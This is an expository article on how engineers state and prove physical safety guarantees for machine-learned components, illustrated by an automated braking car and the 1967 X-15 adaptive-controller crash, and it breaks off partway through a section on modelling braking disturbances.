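# Providing physical performance guarantees for machine learning in safety-critical and human-centric systems

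## What a physical performance guarantee consists of

A physical performance guarantee is a claim, derived by proof or by statistics, that a measurable physical quantity stays within a stated limit while a machine is in use, as long as stated assumptions hold. The quantity might be the distance between a car and a pedestrian, the force of a robot arm against a worker's hand, or the glucose level in a patient's blood. Such claims matter most for safety-critical systems, which the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines as systems whose failure can harm their users, the public or the environment. Aircraft, reactors and cars are examples, and engineers have decades of practice in making them dependable. Much of that practice assumes that somebody wrote down what each part should do, but a machine-learned part has no such description because a training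 algorithm sets its behaviour by fitting it to data.

### The machine and its parts

Control engineers call the physical system being controlled the plant. It could be a car, a robot arm or a patient's glucose metabolism. Sensors measure the plant and its surroundings, a controller turns the measurements into commands, and actuators such as brakes or an insulin pump carry them out. The sensors then measure the changed plant, and the cycle, called a closed loop, repeats. An error in one part of the loop affects the others, so knowing how each part behaves in isolation is not enough to know how the loop behaves. For example, if a sensor overestimates the distance to an obstacle, the car brakes late, and at the next measurement it is closer to the obstacle and moving faster than it should be.

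A learned component is a part of the loop whose behaviour comes from training on data. It is usually a neural network, a function with up to billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs on example inputs are close to the desired ones. The state of the system is the set of quantities that describe it at a given moment, such as position and speed. The safe set contains the states that are within every stated limit. The operating domain is the range of conditions (places, speeds, weather, users) for which the designers built the system and claim the guarantee.

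For example, a car may be travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a pedestrian in its lane. A learned detector finds the pedestrian in the camera images and estimates the distance, and a learned brake controller turns that estimate and the car's speed into a brake command. The plant is the car on its road surface. The state consists of the speed and the remaining gap, the safe set contains every state in which the gap is greater than zero, and the operating domain might be dry city streets in daylight. The car must come to rest before the gap closes. Being in the safe set now is not enough, because at 15 m/s with one metre to go, no brake can keep the car there. Whether it can stop in time depends on how early the detector reports the pedestrian, how quickly the brakes respond and how well the tyres grip.

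Training may end before such a car enters service, or it may continue afterwards. A frozen model keeps the parameters it had on release, while an adaptive system changes some of its parameters in use, as when an insulin pump tunes itself to its wearer. The glossary of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, distinguishes "locked" models from continual or adaptive ones, whose output for the same input may differ before and after a change. According to an FDA discussion paper on changes to medical software, an adaptive device may come to give a different output from the one the regulator first cleared. Evidence about the old parameters then no longer describes the component in use.

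### Property, model, assumptions, certainty

A guarantee consists of a physical property, a model, a set of assumptions and a degree of certainty. The property must concern a measurable quantity. For example, it can be that the gap between a car and a pedestrian never reaches zero, but not that the car drives considerately.

The model is a mathematical description of the plant and its surroundings, from which an engineer can calculate the effects of a command. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that argues for quantitative guarantees on AI systems generally, explains that a guarantee about outcomes needs a model because, without one, engineers can verify only how outputs depend on inputs. For example, an engineer could prove that the brake controller commands full braking whenever the estimated distance falls below 30 metres, but this would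 not show that the car stops.

Assumptions are checkable conditions that must hold in the world for a result about the model to apply to the machine. For example, the road must have at least a certain grip, or the detector must report every pedestrian closer than a certain distance.

As for certainty, a worst-case guarantee covers every situation that the assumptions admit, while a probabilistic guarantee puts a floor under the chance that the limit holds. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) counts both as guaranteed safety by design. Probabilistic guarantees have a complication, because chance enters twice: once in the data from which the engineers worked out the bound, and again in what happens on the road. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, a survey of research on machines that join computing to physical parts,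 recommend stating both:

Pr_D [ Pr_Ω [ guarantee holds ] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here D stands for the collection of data and Ω for the course of events in use. With α = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the claim is that if the engineers repeated the data collection many times, at least 95 per cent of the repetitions would yield a guarantee that holds on at least 999 of every 1,000 approaches to a pedestrian. Describing the system only as "99.9 per cent safe" leaves out δ, and so ignores the possibility that an unrepresentative dataset produced the figure.

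Even a flawless worst-case proof gives only a probabilistic guarantee about the real system, because the model it relies on may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each time step, a property that provably holds on the model for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and n = 100, which is ten seconds of driving at ten steps a second, this lower bound is about 90 per cent.

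### From the model to the real system

Li and colleagues put this dependence into a formula. They write w for the real system and e for the environment it meets in use. On the design side, m is the model and x the materials that go with it, such as training data, calibration logs and the trained network itself. An abstract guarantee, Ĝ, is a property of m and x, which a theorem or a verification program can establish without any physical machine. An operational guarantee, G, is a property of w and e that observation could refute. An assumption, A, is a condition on the whole configuration u = (w, e, m, x). Reading ⊨ as "satisfies", ∧ as "and" and ⇒ as "implies", the scheme is:

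(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

If the model and its design materials satisfy the guarantee, and the assumptions linking the model to the world hold, then the real system also satisfies the guarantee in its real environment.

For the car, Ĝ might be a proof that a mathematical car with this brake network always stops in time. The assumptions might be that real tyres grip at least as well as the modelled ones, and that the detector's errors in the street follow the same distribution as its errors in the calibration data. Researchers call a failure of the second assumption distribution shift. If ice makes the real tyres grip less well than the modelled ones, the proof is still correct for the mathematical car but no longer applies to the real one. The real car may still stop in time, but nobody has shown that it will.

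In the same formula, the trained network is part of x, which creates a problem for adaptive systems. Once learning changes the network, a proof of Ĝ for the old x no longer covers the system. The engineers must either prove Ĝ again or prove it in advance for every network that the updates could produce.

One objection is that streets and hospitals are too complicated for any model to capture. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every method of making a system safe rests on beliefs about the world, and that a model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They add that the guarantee can account for the model's uncertainty. This seems right, though an explicit assumption can be just as false as a tacit one. The reply also depends on researchers writing their assumptions down.

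### What published guarantees assume

Often they do not, or only some of them do. Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024, of which 43 were on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance, the checking and correcting of a system while it operates. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees and tagged each by subject. An assumption could have several tags, so the shares below are out of 637 tags.

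| Subject of the assumption | Share of tags | An example for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | The braking formula matches the real car |
| External constraints | 19.0% | The pedestrian does not run towards the car |
| Physical | 18.7% | The brakes reach full force within a set delay |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% | The detector misses no pedestrian within a set range |

Two tags, for the chosen mathematical abstraction and for the model's fidelity to the plant, make up 49.8 per cent of the total. The rest of the modelling share, about 4 per cent of the total, covers everything specific to neural networks. Human behaviour and equipment faults, which fall under external constraints, together make up about 2 per cent of the total. Perception assumptions are a smaller share of the assumptions that accompany safety guarantees than of those that accompany feasibility or performance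 guarantees, which is the reverse of what one would hope.

Some of this is an artefact, because the survey left out research on interaction between people and machines and so was bound to find few assumptions about people. The survey relied on manual tagging, and it acknowledges that the broad "abstraction" tag may have absorbed assumptions about sensing or networks, and that page limits and writing conventions could explain some omissions. It covers only what researchers put into papers, so a deployed product may come with a much fuller list of assumptions.

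Readers of a published guarantee would do well to look first for missing assumptions. If a paper claims that a car always stops for pedestrians but does not mention missed detections, its proof assumes perfect detection. Starting conditions also need checking, because Li and colleagues found that many safety and robustness results hold only from a declared set of initial states. For example, a proof that assumes a car has 40 metres to brake does not cover a child who steps out 15 metres ahead.

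The survey also includes a good example. Yang and Ozay studied controllers that sometimes lose sensor readings. Their safety proof holds if at most k readings go missing in any window of m measurements, a condition an engineer can check against a log.

### Safe and useless

A robot can avoid collisions by never moving, but then it does no useful work. Li and colleagues therefore tag safety (27 per cent of guarantee tags) separately from performance (18 per cent), by which they mean accuracy, efficiency or cost. The "performance" in "physical performance guarantee" is broader and covers any physical quantity, including a safe distance.

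In robotics, the conflict between the two is called the freezing robot problem. Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024) recount in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* that the term originally described a planner that classifies every path forward as unsafe once its surroundings become complex enough, so that the robot stops or makes pointless manoeuvres. They argue that performance suffers well before the robot freezes. In one earlier experiment, performance fell threefold at crowd densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, whereas in another the robot froze only at 0.55. A car that creeps across every junction has a milder form of the same problem.

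A limit on distance cannot expose this behaviour, because the creeping car satisfies it. The guarantee also needs a second requirement, such as a minimum rate of progress when the road is clear, but meeting either requirement makes the other harder to meet. It is unclear how well robots controlled by machine learning manage both. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) notes that many demonstrations in dense crowds report no tests at densities beyond those used in development.

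### Why learned components defeat the usual method

Engineers of safety-critical systems have traditionally followed the V-model. They analyse the hazards, write requirements for the system, derive a specification for each component, and build the components. They then check each component against its specification and, finally, the whole system against its requirements. The method depends on having written requirements and specifications to check against.

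The National Academies committee observes that a learned component's specification is a set of training examples. Nobody knows how to state as a condition on pixels that an image contains a pedestrian, so there is no formula against which to prove a pedestrian detector correct. The examples also cannot cover every possible input, and the network's behavior on the remaining inputs depends on the regularities it happened to find in training. For example, one system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background.

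Learning algorithms ordinarily minimise the average error over the dataset. Suppose that one image in 10,000 shows a person in a wheelchair at dusk. Missing every such person adds only 0.01 percentage points to a detector's average error, so training will produce a detector that misses them if this reduces errors on ordinary daylight scenes by slightly more. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a member of the committee, says that machine learning researchers have generally looked at average-case accuracy, while safety engineers look at the worst case. According to the National Academies, an error rate of 5 per cent counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, but safety standards demand far lower failure rates. The committee thinks it is essentially impossible to close that gap by statistical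 learning alone. It proposes dividing the operating domain into scenarios and setting a separate accuracy target for each, so that training can no longer give up accuracy on the rare ones, though this helps only with scenarios that somebody has thought to list.

Inputs unlike anything in the training data are harder still. According to the National Academies, drones that had learned to race beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions easily outflew them after a small change to the track. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs can miss some of them, because networks tend to learn only the features that their training task requires. A new kind of object can differ in some respect that never mattered in training and pass as familiar. Engineers can test such an alarm only on novelties they already know about, and must then assume that future ones will resemble them. The National Academies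 committee concludes that no one can check this assumption before the system is in use. In the scheme above, A therefore includes a condition that nobody knows to be true at release.

In the committee's view, proof is only a partial solution because existing methods certify networks against narrow classes of disturbance and do not scale to large networks, so verification must still rely on testing.

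These difficulties come from two different approaches to design. In the webinar that Frueh describes, committee chair George Pappas said that safety engineers restrict the domain until they reach the safety they need, while machine learning aims for models that work everywhere. The safety engineers' approach is better for providing guarantees, because a domain with clear limits lets the assumptions be stated precisely. But the car must then detect when it reaches those limits, for example at nightfall or in fog. If the detector is also learned, it will make mistakes too, and some of them will leave the car driving on in conditions that no proof covers.

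## Why adaptive systems are asked for guarantees before they are accepted

On 15 November 1967 an X-15, an experimental American rocket plane, broke apart in flight and killed its pilot, Air Force Major Michael Adams. Of the three X-15s, only this one had a flight controller that adjusted its own settings in the air. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. People who want adaptive systems proven safe before anyone relies on them still cite the crash.

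### The controller on the X-15

The X-15 flew from thick air up to near-vacuum. A small movement of its tail surfaces turned it sharply in thick air but did almost nothing in near-vacuum. Its controller compared the rotation the pilot asked for with the rotation the sensors measured, multiplied the difference by a number called the gain, and moved the surfaces accordingly. A gain high enough for thin air is too high for thick air, where it makes the aircraft overcorrect and swing back and forth.

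The X-15's adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96, set its own gain. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the gain rose until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, at the verge of instability, and a circuit then lowered it enough to keep the oscillation small. The designers did not need accurate knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics, which NASA counted as an advantage, but this also meant they had no detailed model from which to prove anything about the controller's behavior.

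The MH-96 worked well for most of its 65 flights, and NASA judged it better than the fixed-gain controllers on the other two aircraft for flights out of the atmosphere. It was limited by its actuators, which could move the control surfaces at no more than 26 degrees per second. When a command required more, the surfaces lagged, and the late corrections reinforced the oscillation. Large, slow signals could also saturate the electronics and mask the small, fast oscillation that the circuit relied on to reduce the gain, so the gain rose instead. Because the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, using all their capacity for one left none for the other. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

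### What happened on the last flight

Barshi, Statler and Orr give a timeline in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet (27 km), the motor of a wingtip experiment began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Adams reported warning lights. He switched his main attitude instrument to a mode that pilots used only occasionally, and he later seems to have misread it as being in its usual mode. The aircraft drifted slowly to the right while ground controllers told him he was in good shape. At 10:34:01 he reported a spin.

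The aircraft came out of the spin half a minute later, upside down and diving. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, and drove the control surfaces back and forth to the ends of their travel at full speed. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft, and that the oscillation probably would not have started if Adams had disengaged the MH-96 when he took manual control, as he was supposed to. But they list the controller's design only as a contributing factor. The causes they identify include management's failure to require environmental tests of the experiment, and the failure of both the aircraft's design and ground control to alert the pilot. They think Adams would very likely have survived if ground control had called off the mission at the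 first clear signs of trouble.

*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, a 2008 conference paper by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, emphasises the controller's role more. They simulated the aircraft with the MH-96 and modelled the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, went into a spin and developed a limit cycle, much as the real one had. When they replaced the MH-96 with their own adaptive controller, whose stability they could prove mathematically, the aircraft completed the manoeuvre. They say that with such a controller all 200 or so X-15 flights would have ended safely.

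The simulation does not support such a large claim. Dydek and colleagues had no flight recordings, so the 80 per cent is an assumption. Unlike the real aircraft, the simulated one never recovered from its spin, and its wing-rocking manoeuvre, unlike Adams's, was not excessive. About two thirds of the flights did not use an adaptive controller. The proof accounts for limits on how far the control surfaces can move, but NASA's 1971 report attributes the instability to a limit on how fast they could move. A proof about the controller also would not have prevented the motor from arcing or the pilot from misreading his instrument.

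### How much caution the crash explains

A photograph caption from Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight* cites a NASA report for the claim that the aircraft crashed "due to a stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller", and recommends a more robust controller from the University of Illinois. This summary of the accident is misleading, because NASA's own later analysis begins with an arcing motor and gives the controller a role in the final seconds.

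It is also hard to show that the crash turned engineers against adaptive control. NASA's report on the MH-96, published four years later, is largely favourable. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), a longer version of their study, says that "sobering lessons" about the trade-off between stability and performance moved the field towards controllers with proven stability. That change in research took decades, and the X-15 was one contribution to it. On this evidence, the idea that this one accident kept adaptive controllers out of aircraft for a generation rests mostly on tradition.

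NASA (2015) reports that its engineers reanalysed the X-15 accident while testing an adaptive controller for the Space Launch System, its heavy rocket. They kept a conventional fixed-gain controller and added a simple adaptive part, which increases the response when the rocket strays too far from its commanded attitude and reduces it when unwanted oscillations appear. They designed the adaptive part so that it could be related to classical stability margins, the standard measures of how far a loop is from oscillating. In 2013 they tested it on an F/A-18 jet, flying more than 100 rocket-like trajectories. So the lesson NASA drew from the accident was to limit adaptation and make it analysable rather than abandon it.

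### Reasons to ask for a guarantee first

The argument for guarantees that applies most directly to adaptive systems is that a test result holds only for the version tested. Suppose a city will accept a car only if it fails to stop for a pedestrian on at most one approach in five million. Showing this by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 15 million approaches without a failure, because if the failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. A thousand cars that each meet ten pedestrians a day would need about four years to complete the test, but a brake controller that learns from each day's driving would keep changing during that time, so no single version could complete it.

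A small update may well leave most of the old evidence valid, but somebody has to show that the update is small in the respects that matter for braking. One way is to prove it for every permitted update, and another is to freeze the controller and test each new release. The argument for guarantees is therefore a good one against systems that change without limits, but it does not show that every learned component needs a proof.

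Consent is a different kind of reason to ask for a guarantee. Adams was a test pilot who knew he was flying an experimental aircraft, but a pedestrian has not agreed to take part in a trial of a brake controller. Pedestrians have not individually agreed to human drivers either, but legislatures have accepted that risk on their behalf in exchange for licensing, traffic law and compulsory insurance, and they could do the same for automated cars. The argument therefore supports a public decision about how much risk a company may impose on other people. A guarantee helps with that decision by specifying the risk and the conditions under which it applies, though a long driving record could also help.

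A system with a good safety record may still be at risk of a rare and severe failure. The MH-96 had flown 64 times without losing an aircraft, but even if every flight had carried a 4.6 per cent chance of disaster, a run of 64 safe flights would still have happened one time in twenty. The record was therefore compatible with a very dangerous machine. The two flights with a brief loss of roll control had shown the weakness. Even in 1962, on the fourth test flight of the MH-96, one of its automatic modes opposed the commands of the pilot, Neil Armstrong, and he strayed far from his planned course. *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15* (Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi, 2025) reconstructs that flight and reports that the system often produced limit cycles. Near misses can thus warn of a rare failure if someone is responsible for acting on them, but only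 analysis in advance can warn of a failure that has no milder form.

Someone also has to take responsibility for approving the system. An engineer who approves a bridge can point to calculations, and an engineer who approves a learned brake controller would like something comparable. The X-15 shows that an approval is of little use if nobody has written down the conditions it covers. The wingtip experiment had flown at lower altitudes without trouble, and the programme accepted it for all flight environments. But its motor contained a high-voltage part that arced only in thin air. Stating the maximum altitude the approval covered would have revealed the gap before the flight. This supports making assumptions explicit, which a guarantee requires, though a careful test report can list them too.

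A last reason is that every copy of a program has the same flaws. Human drivers also make mistakes, but they do not all make the same one in the same conditions. For a fleet of a thousand cars making ten approaches a day each, the earlier guarantee of 999 safe approaches in every 1,000 allows ten failures a day. The car therefore needs a much stricter figure, and one failure in five million approaches would mean one every 500 days. Shared software also lets a company correct a flaw in every car at once and learn from the whole fleet's near misses. Adaptive systems lose part of this benefit. If each car learns separately, no two are alike and evidence about one is less useful for judging the others, but if they share what they learn, a bad update reaches all of them overnight.

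### Reasons not to wait

Society accepts many dangerous things without proof that they are safe. Regulators approve a medicine after trials on a sample of patients, even when nobody fully understands how it works, and sometimes learn later that it does harm. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval in the United States, because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Regulators still rely on trials rather than mathematical proofs to approve medicines. Similarly, learner drivers get a licence after a short road test that covers a small fraction of the situations they will meet.

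The comparisons with medicines and drivers both have limits. The tablet a patient takes is the same substance that was tested in the trial, whereas an adaptive system can change after testing. Patients can also refuse a medicine, and usually only they bear its side effects. An examiner can assume a great deal about a person who passes a driving test, such as that they will recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume, because we have long experience of other people doing so, but the same can't be assumed of a neural network. These differences justify requiring more evidence for a learned controller than for a learner driver, but that evidence could still be statistical.

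The more serious objection is that delay also leads to deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation modelled American road deaths over several decades. They compared a policy of allowing automated cars on sale once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. They ran the model under many assumptions about how fast the technology improves and how quickly people adopt it. Waiting did not save lives in the long run under any of these assumptions, and under some it led to more than half a million additional deaths, mainly because human drivers went on killing people in the meantime.

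The result depends on the model's assumptions that somebody knows the cars are 10 per cent safer and that an early disaster would not turn the public against the technology and delay it by years. The safety improvement would be very hard to establish before the cars were in wide use, because the difference is so small and deaths are so rare per kilometre driven. If the estimate were wrong, early release could cause more deaths. Kalra and Groves argue against demanding a large margin of safety, which is different from demanding a guarantee. A regulator could ask for strong evidence that a car is slightly safer than human drivers, or accept weak evidence that it is far safer.

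Refusing to use an adaptive system can also be dangerous. According to NASA, a review of launch vehicle failures between 1990 and 2002 suggested that advanced guidance and control might have mitigated over 40 per cent of the failures caused by other malfunctions. A fixed controller is designed for the vehicle its designers expected, and it may perform badly once an engine or actuator has failed. A car with worn brakes may also stop sooner if its controller has adjusted to the wear. An adaptive system should therefore be compared with the system that would be used instead, which has unproven assumptions of its own.

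Together, these arguments support a requirement in proportion to what the system can do. Where learning can change how a machine brakes or how much insulin it delivers, the changes should have a proven limit, or the system should be retested before each change takes effect. A general rule that nothing may enter service without a proof is much harder to justify, because it would also exclude systems with a long and well-understood record that are safer than what they replace.

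### How safe people want the machine to be

Proposals differ on how much safer than human drivers automated cars must be, ranging from slightly safer to a thousand times safer. In 2017, the German government's ethics commission on automated driving asked for a positive balance of risks, meaning that automated cars should cause less harm than human drivers. The same year, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, assumed that human driving causes about one death per million hours and proposed a rate of one per billion for automated cars. They called it reasonable to assume that society would want this improvement, but did not test the assumption.

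In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu tried to measure how much safety people want. They gave 499 respondents scenarios with different frequencies of traffic deaths. Some respondents judged the risk for self-driving vehicles and others for human-driven ones, so nobody compared the two directly. They then fitted curves relating the frequency of deaths to the share of people who accepted it, and used the curves to find the frequencies at which the two kinds of vehicle were equally acceptable. To be tolerated, self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. The risk that half of the respondents would accept without reservation was about a hundred times lower than the present risk on the roads.

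In the braking example, suppose that attentive human drivers fail to stop on one approach in a million. A system four to five times as safe would fail on at most one approach in four to five million, the figure used above. The human rate is invented for illustration. The multiple is uncertain because it comes from answers to hypothetical questions about very small probabilities, which people find hard to judge.

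Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan studied the reasons for such demands in a 2021 paper, also titled *How safe is safe enough?*. Across three preregistered studies with 4,566 participants, they found that people were reluctant to adopt automated cars unless the cars met extremely high safety standards. They attribute this to two known biases. People distrust algorithms even when the algorithms do better than humans, and most people think they drive better than average. Someone who believes this has little reason to switch to a car that is only safer than the average driver. The biases proved hard to overcome, and the researchers suggest that advocates of automated cars may have been wrong to emphasize safety so much.

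The safety guarantee a person wants before riding in a self-driving car may differ from the one that would benefit them as a pedestrian. A driver who really is much better than average may be right to refuse the car. Pedestrians encounter all kinds of drivers, including drunk and tired ones, so they benefit once the car is safer than those drivers are on average. Surveys that ask people what they would ride in therefore do not show what risk they would accept from other people's cars.

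### Whether proof raises acceptance

None of these studies tests whether proof matters to people. Liu, Yang and Xu varied the number of deaths, and Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan studied how people respond to a stated level of safety. In both, respondents had no reason to ask how anyone knew the number. To find out, researchers would have to describe the same car with the same risk to several groups, telling one that engineers had proved the limit on that risk, another that the car had a long track record, and a third that the manufacturer would pay for any harm.

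The closest evidence comes from research on certification labels. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) reports interviews with 12 people and a survey of a census-representative sample of 302 about labels showing that an AI system had passed an audit. The labels raised trust and willingness to use the systems, especially where the stakes were high. The interviews suggest that labels eased worries about data protection more readily than worries about performance, which are the ones a physical guarantee is meant to address. An audit label is also not a proof, and respondents may have reacted more to the involvement of an independent body than to what it had checked.

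Many people seem to accept adaptive systems without a proof. Waymo's driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, though the company has published no proof that they will always stop for a pedestrian. However, these passengers are not representative of the public because they chose to ride, and the pedestrians who cross in front of the taxis made no such choice. Few passengers or pedestrians could check a proof if they had one. If guarantees do make adaptive systems more acceptable, it is probably because engineers, insurers and officials can read them, and other people rely on those experts' approval.

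## Stating the requirement and bounding the error of the physical model

The engineers of the braking car start with a harm, such as injury to a pedestrian. They turn it into a formula, a permitted failure rate and a description of the roads, so that experts have something they can check. They must then find out how far the real car can depart from the equations in the proof.

### From a harm to a formula

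After listing a system's hazards, engineers estimate how likely and how severe each one is and choose safeguards, according to the National Academies committee. They then write a requirement for each safeguard. For the car, the hazard is hitting a pedestrian and the safeguard is automatic braking. The injury depends largely on the speed of impact, so the requirement could limit that speed. If a car braking at 6 metres per second squared (m/s²) is one metre short of the distance it needs to stop, it hits the pedestrian at about 3.5 m/s, which such a limit might allow. Requiring the gap between car and pedestrian to stay above zero is stricter and avoids arguing over which impacts are tolerable.

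The gap is only a stand-in for the harm. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a stand-in that tracks harm well in ordinary use may stop doing so once a system optimises for the stand-in. For example, a controller trained only to keep the gap open might swerve into a cyclist.

"The car must stop in time" is also too vague to prove. Signal temporal logic, which Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced in 2004, is a notation for requirements on quantities that change continuously over time. In this notation, the car's requirement could be:

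G_[0,60] ( p → ( g > 0 U_[0,5] v = 0 ) )

Here p means that a pedestrian is in the car's lane less than 40 metres ahead, g is the gap and v is the speed. G means "at every moment", the arrow means "implies", U means "until", and the subscripts are time windows in seconds. The formula means that whenever a pedestrian is in the lane ahead during a one-minute drive, the car must stop within five seconds and the gap must stay above zero until it does. Because G applies the condition again at every moment, a car that stops and then rolls into the pedestrian violates the formula.

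No car can satisfy the formula if the pedestrian steps out just in front of it, so the engineers have to add a limit on how close a pedestrian may first appear. The notation also provides a margin, which measures how far the car is from just passing or failing. For the condition g > 0, the margin is the smallest gap during the stop, so a car that halts two metres from the pedestrian has a larger margin than one that halts ten centimetres away, though both pass.

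Real systems need many such requirements. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic arm for removing debris from orbit. Its engineers wrote 20 requirements, on topics such as collisions, the point of contact and grip force, in a restricted form of English that specifies precisely when each condition must hold. When they ran the arm on a physical testbed, they found gaps between what the hardware could do and requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation.

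### How often the car may fail

No machine meets a physical requirement every time, so the engineers also need a permitted failure rate. Under IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, they give each safety function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), depending on how much risk the function has to remove. For functions that work continuously or often, the levels correspond to these rates:

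| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in (years of continuous operation) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 |

Car makers use a related standard, ISO 26262, with levels from A to D. They choose the level based on how severe the injury could be, how often the dangerous situation arises, and whether the driver could still prevent the accident.

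The numerical rates in both standards apply to random hardware failures, such as a chip that burns out. For design errors, including software bugs, the standards prescribe careful development methods instead of a rate. A trained network's mistakes are more like design errors, because it repeats them whenever it receives the same input. A manufacturer could therefore certify the brake computer to a high level without knowing how often the detector misses a pedestrian.

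The best-known target comes from aviation, where regulators allow about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. European guidance explains how they arrived at this figure. Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one such accident in ten million hours from all systems together. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could destroy it, and divided the allowance equally among them. The resulting limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour applies to each kind of failure, not to the whole aircraft, and it depends on the rough guess of 100 failures.

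For the braking car, suppose the target is 10⁻⁷ failures per encounter with a pedestrian, or one in ten million. This illustrative target is twice as strict as the one in five million considered earlier, so showing it by testing alone would take twice as many encounters. At this rate, the fleet of a thousand cars would fail about once in 1,000 days. If each car has its ten daily encounters during two hours of driving, the rate is 5 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, which is in the SIL 2 range and 500 times the aviation figure.

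The target has to cover every cause of failure. If the engineers divide it equally between the detector, the brake controller and the physical model, each may fail about three times in 100 million encounters. Redundancy can make such figures easier to reach. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two components fail independently, each once in n uses, both fail together once in n² uses. Two sensors that each miss one pedestrian in 6,000 would then keep the detector within its share. But a camera and a laser scanner can both fail in the same fog, so engineers cannot assume independence.

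### Writing down the operating domain

A failure rate applies only to the conditions in which the car drives. ISO 34503, a 2023 standard for describing the operating domains of automated vehicles, sorts these conditions into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environment (such as weather and light) and moving elements (such as traffic and people). A short version for the car might look like this:

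| Condition | Permitted range | How the car can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Mapped city streets | Satellite positioning and a map |
| Speed | At most 15 m/s | Wheel sensors |
| Light and weather | Daylight; no rain, fog or snow | Camera and rain sensor |
| Surface | Allows braking of at least 6 m/s², even downhill | Only indirectly, before the car brakes |

The condition in the last row is the hardest to check. The car can measure the tyres' maximum grip directly only when they are close to losing it, so in normal driving it has to estimate the grip from signs such as temperature, rain and slight wheel slip. A domain can therefore be clearly defined and still include a condition that the car cannot confirm.

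The overall failure rate also depends on the mix of conditions. Suppose the car fails once in 100 million encounters on dry roads and once in 100,000 on wet ones. If 0.9 per cent of encounters happen on wet roads, the overall rate is 10⁻⁷ and the car meets its target. In a city where 30 per cent of encounters happen on wet roads, the same car fails 30 times as often as the target allows. The National Academies committee proposes separate accuracy targets for each scenario, as well as learning methods that keep the risk (the severity of the harm multiplied by its probability) below a tolerance for a range of possible mixes. The engineers can also exclude wet roads, as in the table, but then the car can't be used in the rain.

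### The stopping distance

The simplest model of the plant treats braking as a delay followed by constant deceleration:

distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

The first term is the distance the car covers before the brakes take hold. The second is the braking distance under constant deceleration, which grows with the square of the speed. At 15 m/s with a delay of 0.3 seconds, the car travels 4.5 metres before it starts to slow. If it then decelerates at 6 m/s², a plausible figure for a dry road, it needs another 18.8 metres to stop, for a total of 23.3 metres. At 4 m/s², as on a wet road, the total is 32.6 metres.

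Whether the guarantee holds therefore depends on the claimed road condition. If a pedestrian appears 25 metres ahead, the car stops in time on the dry road but not on the wet one. If the pedestrian appears 23.3 metres ahead, which is the stopping distance on the dry road, a car on the wet road will still be moving at 8.7 m/s (31 km/h) when it reaches them. To stop within that distance on the wet road, the car would have to slow to about 12.5 m/s before the pedestrian appeared. By comparison, an extra tenth of a second of delay adds only 1.5 metres to the stopping distance.

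### Allowing for what the model leaves out

Real deceleration is not constant. It varies with tyre temperature, load, brake wear and the road surface. Engineers can allow for this by adding a disturbance to the model:

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ) + wₖ, with wₖ in W

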